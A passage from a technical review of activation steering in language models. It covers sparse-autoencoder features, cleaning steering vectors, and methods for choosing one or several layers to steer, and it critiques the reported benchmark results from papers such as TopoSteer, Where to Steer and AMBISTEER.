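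Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the features that had a measurable effect on the output. Steering then performed almost as well as LoRA, a method of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but still worse than prompting. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench starts from a fixed list of concepts. Their result therefore shows that some features steer well, but not that an autoencoder will have a good feature for any given behaviour.

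Searching for a steering strength adds more computation. Jørgensen and Hansen tried 20 strengths with 20 responses each, or 400 responses per feature. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict from the decoder's weights alone which features would need strong steering. Features with close neighbours in the decoder tended to need less steering for the same effect, with a rank correlation of up to −0.546. The prediction weakened in deep layers, and on Qwen3-8B it could separate steerable features from unsteerable ones but couldn't rank the steerable ones. It may help shorten a list of candidate features, but it can't replace the search for a strength.

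Sparse features can also be a starting point for optimisation. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) steers answers towards the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which classifies learning goals from remembering to creating. Under AxBench's scoring, its method scored best on five of the six levels, but only slightly ahead of a vector optimised without an autoencoder (0.950 against 0.907 on "Understand", for example). Contrastive Activation Addition, which uses the mean difference, scored 0.752 on "Understand", making it much more competitive than the mean difference was in the original benchmark.

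### Cleaning a vector

An autoencoder can also filter the activations before a mean difference or probe is computed. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, pass the positive and negative activations through the encoder and average each feature within each group. They keep the $k$ features whose averages differ most, set the rest to zero and rebuild the activations. They then compute the mean difference or train the probe on the rebuilt activations. They expect features that differ little between the groups to contribute mostly noise.

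They tested this at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an autoencoder of 131,072 features and 50 prompts for each of six behaviours. The score is the percentage of prompts on which steering added a desired response, compared with no steering. Averaged over the six behaviours, their results are:

| Calculation | No cleaning | $k$ = 1,000 | $k$ = 2,000 | $k$ = 5,000 | $k$ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
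| Mean difference | 19.7 | 23.3 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 23.0 |
| Linear probe | 17.3 | 13.7 | 14.0 | 16.3 | 12.3 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that cleaning generally helps, but they compare the best of four values of $k$ for each behaviour with the single uncleaned result. When the same $k$ is used for every behaviour, cleaning makes the probe worse at all four values. It improves the mean difference by up to 3.6 points, or about two prompts out of 50. There is also no steady trend as $k$ grows, so part of the gain may be chance.

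This kind of filtering is unlikely to help much, because it keeps the features that differ most between the positive and negative examples, and an unwanted difference such as answer length can be among the largest. Filtering can remove random noise, but so can adding more examples. To remove a consistent unwanted difference, someone has to inspect the remaining features and decide which ones don't belong, as Hiramatsu and colleagues did when they found components for rejecting requests inside an "unsafe" vector.

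This kind of inspection is the best reason to use an autoencoder. Where a public one exists for the model and layer, using it takes little work and gives a rough description of what a vector contains. Training one from scratch to steer a single behaviour is hard to justify, because the mean difference needs only a modest set of labelled examples and the autoencoder may have no feature for the behaviour.

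## Choosing a single layer

A steering vector that works at one layer can have no effect a few layers away, or the opposite effect. In *TOPOSTEER*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model towards conscientious answers, one layer at a time. Steering the early layers hardly changed the answers. Steering layer 15 of 32 made them more conscientious, but steering some other layers made them less conscientious than with no steering.

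### Too early and too late

In the first few layers, the model has not yet computed the information the behaviour depends on. To represent agreement with a mistaken user, it has to gather the user's claim through attention and combine it with stored knowledge, which takes several layers. A mean difference read before then reflects little more than the words in the two texts. In CAA's pairs, those words differ only in the letter A or B, so the mean difference is close to zero if the letters are balanced.

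At the other end of the network, the model has almost finished. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the unembedding gives each possible next token $w$ a score $u_w \cdot h$, where $u_w$ is that token's row of weights, and converts the scores into probabilities. If someone adds a vector after the last layer, the score becomes

$$u_w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = u_w \cdot h + \alpha\, u_w \cdot v$$

The last term doesn't depend on the prompt. A vector added here can make the word "sorry" more likely everywhere, but it can't change how the model interprets a request, because no later layers process the change. This fits the results of Subramani and colleagues, whose optimised vectors worked well in the middle of GPT-2 and badly at both ends.

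### Reading at one layer and steering at another

The extraction layer and the steering layer are separate choices, although most people use the same layer for both. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a mean difference read at a later layer $m$ is related to one read at an earlier layer $\ell$, at the same token position, by

$$v_m = v_\ell + \sum_{j=\ell}^{m-1} \Delta_j$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the average difference between what layer $j$ adds for the positive examples and what it adds for the negative ones. The later vector therefore contains the earlier one, unless the layers in between cancel it, plus whatever those layers have worked out about the behaviour.

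Adding $v_\ell$ at layer $m$ leaves out those later contributions. Adding $v_m$ at layer $\ell$ supplies them too early, and the layers in between may then add similar contributions, making the total change larger than intended. Extracting and adding the vector at the same layer avoids these problems and keeps the search small, since a 32-layer model has 32 matched choices but 1,024 possible pairs. Ye and colleagues searched over both layers, which is reasonable in a study of where good vectors come from but takes a lot of computation for someone who wants one working vector.

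### A layer sweep

The standard way to choose a layer is to try them all:

1. Run the extraction data through the model once and save the activations at every layer. One pass per text is enough, because the model computes all the layers anyway.
2. Calculate a steering vector for each layer.
3. Take a separate set of questions, the selection data. For each layer, add that layer's vector at several strengths, including negative ones, and measure the behaviour.
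4. Check that the text is still fluent and still answers the question.
5. Keep the layer with the largest effect among those that pass the check.

The third step takes most of the computation. With 32 layers, four strengths and 50 questions, it requires 6,400 steered runs. That is manageable when each run produces one letter, but much slower when each run produces a paragraph that a judge model has to evaluate.

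Activation vectors differ in length from layer to layer, so a layer tested at only one strength may do badly just because the steering was too weak there. Trying several strengths at each layer helps avoid this problem, which affects raw mean differences less than vectors rescaled to length one.

Panickssery and colleagues carried out the best-known sweep, for CAA, in 2023. Their vectors worked best at layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter one. These layers are 35 to 41 per cent of the way up. In the researchers' plots, activations began to group by behaviour slightly lower, about a third of the way up. Hao and colleagues later swept the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on similar questions, and again found the strongest effects in the early-to-middle layers.

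These results are probably the source of the common advice to steer near the middle of the model. The middle layers are a good place to start a sweep, but nearly all of these results come from multiple-choice questions about personality and attitudes to AI, and other targets behave differently.

### Why the easiest layer to detect at can be the wrong one

A linear probe can be accurate at a layer where steering has no effect, so steering where the probe is most accurate is not a reliable way to choose a layer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested this on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, using five kinds of prompt with a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of" or "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". For each kind, Billa chose one answer as the target, calculated the difference between the mean activations for prompts with that answer and prompts with other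 answers, and added it to the activations for the other prompts. The probes were more than 93 per cent accurate at every layer, including the first, but steering at the early layers did not make the target answer any more likely.

Some of that accuracy may come from class imbalance. In the sequence task, the target was "November", the correct answer to only 10 of the 433 prompts. If the probe was separating these from the rest, always guessing "not November" would be about 98 per cent accurate. Even with balanced classes, a probe can rely on information about the answer that later layers don't use.

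Billa's alternative needs no training. It uses the logit lens, a technique from 2020 that applies the model's own unembedding to an intermediate activation, as though the remaining layers did not exist. His predictor, $A_{\text{lin}}$, is the share of prompts for which this early reading already gives the right answer $t_i$:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\underset{w}{\arg\max}\; u_w \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell^{(i)}) = t_i\right]$$

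Here $\mathrm{norm}$ is the rescaling step before the unembedding. The predictor was zero for all five tasks from layer 0 to layer 15 and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. Across layers, its rank correlation with the steering effect was between 0.72 and 0.87, depending on the task. These figures are inflated because the predictor and the steering effect both rise with depth. After controlling for depth, the correlation over all five tasks was 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant.

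The table shows how much the probability of the target answer increases under each of four rules for choosing the layer. Billa left out two of the probe results because those tasks had too few target prompts.

| Task | Best layer, found by trying all | Highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ | Always layer 24 | Most accurate probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word changes | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
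| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

$A_{\text{lin}}$ picks the best layer, or one almost as good, in every row, but only if the final layer is excluded. When the final layer is included, $A_{\text{lin}}$ picks it for geography, although steering there has only 0.1 per cent of the best effect. Always using layer 24, the second-to-last, requires no measurement and does almost as well. The vectors for word changes and analogies came from only four and three target prompts, respectively. The table is therefore better evidence against the probe than for $A_{\text{lin}}$, though the probe did choose a decent layer for arithmetic.

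The tuned lens is more accurate than the plain unembedding, but it led to worse layer choices except for geography. It adds a trained correction at each layer to show more faithfully what the model will eventually predict. It found the answers at earlier layers, but steering at the layers it recommended gave only 8 per cent of the best possible effect for analogies, 47 per cent for sequences and a slightly negative effect for arithmetic. Billa's explanation is that the steering vector itself has to pass through the plain unembedding. If multiplying the vector by the unembedding doesn't favour the target word, adding the vector won't either.

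### Where the predictor fails

Billa also used the highest $A_{\text{lin}}$ at any layer to predict whether a concept can be steered. He built pairs of classes with matching prompts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, and tested about two dozen pairs on five models. The rank correlation between the predictor and the largest steering effect ranged from 0.86 to 0.91.

Much of this correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers are close to zero. When Billa kept only concepts with $A_{\text{lin}}$ above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50 on Pythia-2.8B and 0.52 on Gemma-2-2B, but stayed between 0.84 and 0.93 on Qwen-1.5B, Qwen-7B and Llama-8B. The smallest model has the highest of these correlations, although Billa describes the predictor as strong on larger models. Each correlation is computed from 9 to 14 concepts, so the differences may be due to chance. An $A_{\text{lin}}$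 near zero is a good reason not to try a mean-difference vector for a word, but a middling value is little help in predicting how well one will work.

Odd and even numbers are the clearest failure. Their $A_{\text{lin}}$ was 0.27, higher than for several concepts that steered well, but steering changed the probability by less than 0.01. When Billa multiplied the vector by the unembedding, more than 13,000 other tokens scored higher than "odd". He also lists "he" and "she" as a failure, with an effect of 0.012, and explains that "she" was already likely before steering. But his table of the same concepts gives an effect of 0.151 for this pair, which would make it one of the best, so that case is unclear.

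The larger limitation is that $A_{\text{lin}}$ needs a single correct next token, which flattery and refusal don't have. For refusal in a small Llama model with 16 layers, Billa instead measured how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless requests, which is a form of detection. This measure had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect over the eight layers he steered, although separation was already 65 to 88 per cent in the first three layers, where steering did nothing useful.

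Refusal could be steered from the middle layer upwards, in line with the CAA sweeps, but changing a specific word required a later layer. To turn London into Paris, Billa had to steer at layer 22 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, where the model continued "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". The same method changed nothing at layer 13, the middle layer. This makes sense because adding a fixed amount to the score of "Paris" is enough to make a model say it, and late layers are well suited to that. A refusal takes different words depending on the request, so the model needs some layers after the steered one to choose them.

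### Choosing from the extraction data alone

Choosing the layer from the activations that produced the vector would avoid a sweep, which needs extra questions and thousands of runs. LayerNavigator, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025, sums two scores for each layer. Nguyen and colleagues describe it and compare it with their own method, TopoSteer. Both methods first standardise the activations at each layer, so that every number in them has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across the examples.

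LayerNavigator's first score measures how far apart the positive and negative activations are along the steering vector. Let $m$ be the gap between the two averages in that direction and $s^2$ the variance within the groups. With groups of equal size, the score is

$$D = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + 4s^2}$$

It is close to 1 when the groups are far apart and narrow, and close to 0 when they overlap. The second score measures consistency. If $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two activations in pair $i$, it is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the steering vector $v$:

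$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \cdot v}{\lVert \delta_i\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

This equals 1 when every pair points the same way. The selected layer is the one with the highest $D + C$. Both terms seem sensible, since a mean difference should represent its pairs best when the pairs point in similar directions and when the groups are distinct.

TopoSteer measures how spread out the pair differences are. Treat each $\delta_i$ as a point, and join all the points with straight lines so that every point is connected to every other and the total length is as small as possible. This network is called a minimum spanning tree. The score is its length:

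$$L = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{tree}} \text{length}(e)$$

The layer with the longest tree wins. The calculation reuses the saved activations and needs no more runs of the model.

The two methods can rank layers in opposite orders because scatter lowers one score and raises the other. Keep the two averages fixed and multiply all the variation around them by $\sigma$. The tree becomes $\sigma$ times longer, while $D$ falls to

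$$D(\sigma) = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + 4\sigma^2 s^2}$$

In a two-dimensional example by Nguyen and colleagues, quadrupling the scatter raises the tree's length from 4.8 to 19.2 and lowers $D$ from 0.98 to 0.78. They prove that the two scores always move in opposite directions in this situation. Real layers differ in other ways too, so the methods sometimes pick the same one.

The proof shows that TopoSteer is different but doesn't establish that it is better. Moving every point by the same amount leaves the tree's length unchanged, so the score does not depend on the average of the differences, which is the mean-difference vector itself. The distance between the positive and negative groups affects the score only through the standardisation, where a larger distance makes the tree shorter. All else being equal, TopoSteer therefore gives a lower score to a layer where the behaviour is more distinct.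 It is hard to see why this should find good layers for a single vector, particularly as Braun attributes the failures of steering to behaviours that one direction approximates badly.

Nguyen and colleagues recognise part of the problem. If the pairs form two clusters, one long line joins them, and the average vector may point into the empty space between the clusters and represent neither. They therefore also report the longest line as a share of the total. Their own data splits this way because the answers are "Yes" or "No", and each pair's difference includes a step from one word to the other, in a direction that depends on which word marks the behaviour. These steps cancel in the average when the answers are balanced, but they divide the 700 pairs into two groups of 350 at every layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. One long line has a limited effect on the tree's total length because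 the tree has 699 lines. For the behaviour they show in detail, removing the yes–no direction did not change which five layers scored highest.

### How well these rules work with one layer

Nguyen and colleagues tested six behaviours on five models, always with a steering strength of 1. For each behaviour, they used about 700 pairs for extraction and 100 questions for evaluation. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the behaviour. "Random" means a random layer from the middle third of the model. The last column shows results for a variant of TopoSteer that rescales every pair difference to length one before building the tree.

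| Model | Unsteered | Random | $D$ alone | LayerNavigator | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 73.8 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 80.0 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 63.9 | 61.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.1 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 83.2 | 83.2 |
| Average | 75.3 | 76.6 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

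On the two largest Qwen models, no rule moves the result by as much as one point. High starting scores explain only some of this. Before steering, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the matching answer with a probability of 98 per cent for self-awareness but only 61 per cent for religion, which the best rule raised to just 63 per cent. A strength of 1 may have been too weak for these models. Because steering barely works on them in this test, the results can't show which layer is best.

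Where steering works, the differences between the rules are mostly small. TopoSteer and its rescaled variant each beat LayerNavigator on three models and lose on two. Separability alone does no better on average than a random middle layer, which is more evidence that the layer where a behaviour is easiest to detect is not necessarily the one to steer. The preprint's claim of ten wins in fifteen comparisons includes steering at two and three layers and holds only for the rescaled variant. The original score wins seven and loses seven.

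The variant's only large gain over LayerNavigator is 7.5 points, on the smallest Qwen model. Without that model, their averages are 81.1 and 81.0. For this model, the variant chose the last of the 36 layers for all six behaviours, while LayerNavigator chose layers between 21 and 25. A vector added after the last layer's computation changes the scores of "Yes" and "No" by almost the same amount for every question. This can raise the average by correcting a model that leans too far towards one of the two words, without helping it to tell which answer fits the behaviour. Open-ended answers would be a better test of whether the last layer is a good choice.

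These scores don't yet justify skipping the sweep if a few dozen spare questions are available. They may help narrow the sweep to a few candidate layers when each steered run takes a lot of compute.

### A different layer for each input

All these methods use the same layer for every prompt. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) argue that the best layer depends on the prompt, and they show how this can happen in a tiny model with two numbers per activation. The model replaces negative numbers with zero between its first and second layers. In one example, the vector for the first layer lowers the second number by 6. If an input has −8 there, lowering it has no effect, because the model sets the number to zero either way. If an input has 16 there, the change remains and spoils the result. The first input is best steered at layer 1 and the second at layer 2, and steering either at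 the wrong layer makes the behaviour less likely than no steering.

They then measured the effect in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, using 13 sets of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded the log-probability of the positive answer minus that of the negative answer, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the slope of this line steerability. Choosing the best layer for every question after the fact raised the average steerability of CAA's vectors by 55 per cent on Llama and 86 per cent on Qwen, compared with using one fixed layer per behaviour. The best layer was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer on Llama and 6.5 layers away on Qwen.

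Some gain was guaranteed, because the best of 32 or 40 layers can't be worse than any one of them. The gain is useful in practice only if the best layer can be predicted from the question. Gadgil and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the layer from the question's embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model produces to summarise the question's meaning. They train it on 40 per cent of the questions, tune it on 10 per cent and test it on the rest.

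They also apply it to Learn to Steer (L2S), in which a trained network predicts a separate steering vector for each input. L2S reads the input at one layer and can add the vector at another. The table shows the average steerability and, in brackets, the percentage of questions that steering moved in the intended direction.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| CAA, one layer per behaviour | 1.26 (75%) | 1.49 (83%) |
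| CAA, predicted layer | 1.50 (85%) | 1.68 (85%) |
| L2S, one layer per behaviour | 2.10 (90%) | 1.89 (88%) |
| L2S, predicted layer | 2.36 (92%) | 2.07 (92%) |

For CAA, predicting the layer raises steerability by 19 per cent on Llama and 12 per cent on Qwen, roughly a third and a seventh, respectively, of the gain that perfect layer choices would have given. The improvement is consistent, and it remained when Gadgil and colleagues changed the system message or added text to the prompt that the predictor had not seen in training. But L2S at one fixed layer beats CAA with a predicted layer on both models, so adapting the vector to the input helped more than adapting the layer.

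The results on longer answers are harder to interpret. For safety on Llama, CAA's steerability rose from −0.05 to 0.86, but steering moved only 56 per cent of the examples in the right direction, up from 48 per cent. For truthfulness, the main results list the same two CAA scores for both models, 0.715 and 0.830, which looks like a copying error. With L2S on Qwen, the predicted layer did slightly worse than the fixed one.

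Collecting the predictor's training data can take more computation than choosing a fixed layer. Training the predictor requires a correct layer for each of hundreds of questions, while choosing a fixed layer requires only a reliable average, which a few dozen questions may provide. With 32 layers and six nonzero strengths, a sweep over 400 training questions takes 76,800 steered runs per behaviour, compared with 9,600 for a fixed-layer sweep over 50 questions. Gadgil and colleagues say that collecting the training data takes no more computation, since both methods require a sweep. This is true of their experiment, where both sweeps use the same questions.

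Training the network itself takes less than a minute on one graphics processor. Running the embedding model and the predictor adds at most a second per prompt. The best results rely on an embedding model that OpenAI offers only through its paid interface. An open embedding model also worked, with slightly smaller gains.

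## Applying a vector over a range of layers

An experimenter can steer several layers in the same run, such as layers 14, 15 and 16, or all of a model's layers. They can either read one vector at a single layer and add it at every layer in the range, or read a separate vector at each layer and add each one at the layer it came from.

Reusing one vector makes sense only if the behaviour has about the same direction throughout the range. *Steering at the Source* (2026) compared persona vectors from different depths of a Qwen and a Llama model and found that the vectors' structure shifts at a particular layer. A vector extracted below that layer may poorly match the behaviour's direction above it. Activations also differ in length between layers, so the same vector changes them proportionally more at some layers than at others. Using a separate vector for each layer largely avoids both problems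 and requires no extra runs of the model.

### How the additions accumulate

Write what one layer does as $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $f_\ell$ stands for its attention and MLP steps together. Suppose steering has shifted the activation entering this layer by $\delta_\ell$. The residual stream carries the shift forward unchanged, and the layer also responds to it by adding something different from what it would have added otherwise:

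$$r_\ell = f_\ell(h_\ell + \delta_\ell) - f_\ell(h_\ell)$$

If the experimenter adds vectors at $K$ consecutive layers, starting at layer $a$, the total shift just after the last addition is

$$\delta = \alpha\sum_{\ell=a}^{a+K-1} v_\ell \;+\; \sum_{\ell=a}^{a+K-2} r_\ell$$

When the vectors are all close to the same $v$, the first sum is about $K\alpha v$. Five additions at a strength of 1 therefore act roughly like one addition at a strength of 5. The second sum makes this only approximate, because the layers in between may reinforce the added vectors or partly cancel them.

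Adding a vector at each layer in a range still differs from making one large addition, because the shift builds up gradually and only the later layers process a large one. Adding $K\alpha v$ all at once at layer $a$ would make every layer in the range process the full shift.

### Counting the same difference twice

When each layer has its own vector, the vectors overlap, because each later one mostly contains the earlier ones. Suppose the vectors at five successive layers point in the same direction and have lengths 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. The experimenter adds each one at a strength of 1. Assume for now that the layers' own outputs don't change in response.

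| Layer in the range | Length of its vector | Total shift, adding whole vectors | Total shift, adding increments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Second | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Fourth | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Fifth | 1.8 | 7.0 | 1.8 |

At the fifth layer, the positive examples lie 1.8 from the negative ones on average. Adding whole vectors pushes an activation 7.0, nearly four times as far. The last column avoids this by adding the first vector and then, at each later layer, only the increment, which is the difference between that layer's vector and the one before. The increments add up to the last vector:

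$$v_a + (v_{a+1} - v_a) + \dots + (v_b - v_{b-1}) = v_b$$

Each increment is one layer's own contribution to the difference. *Steering at the Source* splits these contributions further by reading persona vectors from the output of each attention step and each MLP before that output is added to the stream. When these vectors were added back one at a time at a strength of 2.5, only those from the attention steps at layer 20 in Qwen (layer 19 for hallucination) and layer 14 in Llama strengthened the trait substantially. Real increments may therefore be much more uneven than the steps of 0.2 in the example. If one layer makes most of the useful contribution, the other layers in a wide range add little except length.

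The usual way of using persona vectors avoids double counting. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes taking the final persona vector from the single layer with the strongest steering effect.

Increments can still overshoot if the later layers do respond to the first addition. Suppose each later layer processes the steered activation as it would a positive example and adds 0.2 by itself. The first vector alone then produces the full 1.8, and adding the increments as well gives 2.6. The right amount to add therefore depends on how the model responds to the first vector, which cannot be measured in the unsteered model.

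### Vectors that go stale

A vector read from the unsteered model describes activations as they are when nobody intervenes. Once a push at layer 10 has changed what arrives at layer 15, the vector for layer 15 may no longer fit. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the usual procedure, in which the experimenter reads all the vectors in one pass and adds them together, ignores this. They call it simultaneous steering and compare it with a sequential version:

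1. Choose the best layer and its vector from the unsteered model.
2. Run the extraction data through the model again with that vector switched on.
3. Recalculate the vectors and the layer scores from the new activations.
4. Add a vector at the best layer not yet in use, and repeat from step 2 until there are enough layers.

Each added layer needs another pass over the extraction data. The procedure can also choose a second layer below the first. Steering at the second layer then changes the activations at the first, so the first vector is out of date, and the procedure doesn't recompute it.

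Reading the vectors again sounds like a cure for double counting, but it isn't one. The push goes into both halves of every contrast pair, so it cancels when one half is subtracted from the other. Let $R_i^{+}$ and $R_i^{-}$ be the total responses of the layers between the push and layer $m$ to the two halves of pair $i$. The new vector is

$$v'_m = v_m + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^{+} - R_i^{-}\right)$$

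The new vector differs from the old one only if the layers respond to steering differently on the positive and negative examples, for instance because the positive example already shows the behaviour as strongly as it can.

To find out how far there is still to go, the experimenter would have to compare the steered negative examples with the unsteered positive ones:

$$g_m = \mu_m^{+} - \tilde{\mu}_m^{-}$$

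where $\tilde{\mu}_m^{-}$ is the average negative activation with the earlier push switched on. In the five-layer example with responding layers, $g_m$ is zero after the first addition, so there is nothing left to add. This takes no more passes than the sequential procedure. It does assume that the average positive activation is the right place to stop, which may not hold when the extraction data are quizzes and the target is ordinary conversation.

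### One, two or three layers

Nguyen and colleagues tested both procedures on the same six behaviours and five models as in their single-layer tests, with a strength of 1 at every steered layer. The table gives the average probability, in per cent, of the answer that matches the behaviour when LayerNavigator is used to choose the layers.

| Model | Unsteered | One layer | Two, simultaneous | Three, simultaneous | Two, sequential | Three, sequential |
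|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 73.8 | 81.4 | 75.1 | 80.6 | 75.2 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 86.4 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 66.2 | 64.9 | 66.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 83.4 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 83.0 | 82.9 |
| Average | 75.3 | 77.7 | 79.9 | 78.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |

Applying the vector at a second layer raises the average by about two points, almost entirely because of the two Llama models, and adding a third layer lowers it by one point. When TopoSteer is used to choose the layers, the averages for one, two and three layers are 78.0, 79.3 and 79.4, so the third layer makes hardly any difference.

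The sequential procedure changes LayerNavigator's results by at most 1.3 points in any row, as one would expect if most of the push cancels in the subtraction. The largest change overall is a drop from 77.4 with simultaneous steering to 73.1 with sequential steering, for Llama 3B steered at three layers with the rescaled variant of TopoSteer. The sequential procedure can pick different layers as well as different vectors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stale vectors. Still, it gives little reason to run the extra passes when steering two or three layers. Staleness could matter more with a stronger push or a much wider range of layers.

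Averages don't show how steering affects individual behaviours, so the next table gives four cases, again with LayerNavigator and simultaneous steering. The numbers in brackets are perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. Lower values usually mean more fluent text.

| Model and behaviour | Unsteered | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
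| Llama 8B, conscientiousness | 82.1 (12.8) | 85.3 (12.8) | 90.5 (12.7) | 93.8 (12.8) |
| Llama 3B, self-improvement | 71.0 (25.1) | 76.0 (25.3) | 82.0 (25.4) | 64.2 (25.6) |
| Qwen 3B, conscientiousness | 69.4 (5.1) | 61.3 (5.3) | 52.2 (7.6) | 51.6 (9.7) |
| Qwen 32B, conscientiousness | 95.6 (3.5) | 95.8 (4.5) | 95.9 (7.9) | 95.9 (11.0) |

The first row shows the result people hope for when they widen a range. In the second row, adding the third layer lowers the score by more than the earlier gain, although the text stays as fluent as before. On Llama 3B, three of the six behaviours fell like this and three kept rising, which explains why the average dropped from 81.4 to 75.1. Overshooting is a plausible cause, since three vectors at full strength move an activation about three times the distance between the two groups. However, steering at the three layers selected by TopoSteer still scored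 76.5 on self-improvement, so which layers are used matters, as well as how many.

On Qwen 3B, LayerNavigator chose layer 21, then layers 21 and 22, then layers 21 to 23. Steering at layer 21 alone moves the model in the wrong direction, and the added layers do the same. For religion, the score falls from 60.0 to 54.4 with one layer, 50.3 with two and 50.1 with three. If the questions are split evenly between yes and no, a model that always gives the same answer would score 50, so the steering may simply have made the model do that.

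The rescaled variant of TopoSteer instead steers the last layers of this model. Its conscientiousness score rises to 77.9 with layer 35 steered, 82.4 with layers 34–35 and 84.9 with layers 33–35. Few or no later layers remain to alter the effect, so the additions sum. As with steering the last layer alone, the gain may come only from correcting a bias towards answering "yes" or "no".

In the fourth row, applying the vector to more layers of Qwen 32B raises the target behaviour score by less than half a point and triples the perplexity. This is the easiest result in the table to miss when a paper reports only the target behaviour.

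The best width also varies between models. In a separate search over many scoring rules, Nguyen and colleagues tried one, two, three and five layers. Two or three layers worked best for every behaviour on Llama 3B, while five layers worked best for five of the six behaviours on Llama 8B. They chose these best results using the test questions, which inflates the scores. Each extra layer also added the vector again at full strength, so Llama 8B may have needed stronger steering rather than a wider range of layers. Testing one layer at a strength of 3 would have helped check this.

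### Comparisons with the total strength matched

*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to a fair test. It steers three models that answer questions about images, each with about 8 billion parameters. The steering is meant to change how a model handles an ambiguous question, such as "What is the man holding?" when the picture shows several men. In one dataset, the model should ask which man the user means, and in the other it should answer for each of them. When the question is clear, it should answer directly.

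They tried every layer with strengths of 1 and −1 and measured the difference in open-ended answers, averaged over the models and datasets. Layer 21 was the best single layer, and layers 20 to 24 were the best block of five. They then searched for a strength separately for each width, dividing the strengths by the number of layers. For multiple-choice vectors in CAA's format, they tried strengths from 0.5 to 4 on the single layer and from 0.1 to 0.8 on each of the five layers, so the totals covered the same range. They excluded any strength at which more than 5 per cent of responses degenerated, meaning that they repeated some four-token sequence so that it appeared at least eight times. In one setting every negative strength failed this test, so they used the least damaging one.

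The table gives the percentage of questions the models handled appropriately, averaged over the three models and two datasets. Every condition includes an instruction in the prompt. "By question" means that a linear probe first classified each question as ambiguous or unambiguous, and the result determined whether the steering pushed towards the target behaviour or away from it.

| Vectors | Direction of steering | One layer | Five layers |
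|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice pairs | Always towards the behaviour | 60.8 | 59.0 |
| Multiple-choice pairs | By question | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Free-form responses | Always towards the behaviour | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Free-form responses | By question | 70.9 | 71.6 |

Applying the vector at five layers did no better than applying it at one. The scores differ by less than two points in every row, and neither width is always ahead. Choosing the direction for each question adds 12 points or more, so it would have been a better use of effort than widening the range. The instruction alone averaged 61.6, and always steering towards the behaviour didn't improve on that at either width.

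The selected strengths hint at an advantage for ranges. For pushes towards the behaviour, the search chose 24 strengths for each width, counting both kinds of vector. The total over five layers was larger than the single-layer strength in 19 cases and equal in the other five. The pattern was weaker for pushes away from the behaviour. Perhaps a model tolerates a larger total when it builds up gradually. Alternatively, the additions at layers 22 to 24 may do less because fewer layers remain to act on them, so the range needs a larger total for the same effect. The larger total didn't lead to better answers.

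Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, report that ranges steer more strongly than single layers. They studied models that generate both text and images with the same weights. A vector from sentence pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad" can also make the generated images happier. They cite representation engineering by Zou and colleagues among the work that had steered several or all layers successfully, and they compare seven configurations in each model. In UniAR, which has 36 layers, these are:

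| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Range | 7–10 | 16–19 | 25–28 |

The seventh configuration steers all the layers at once.

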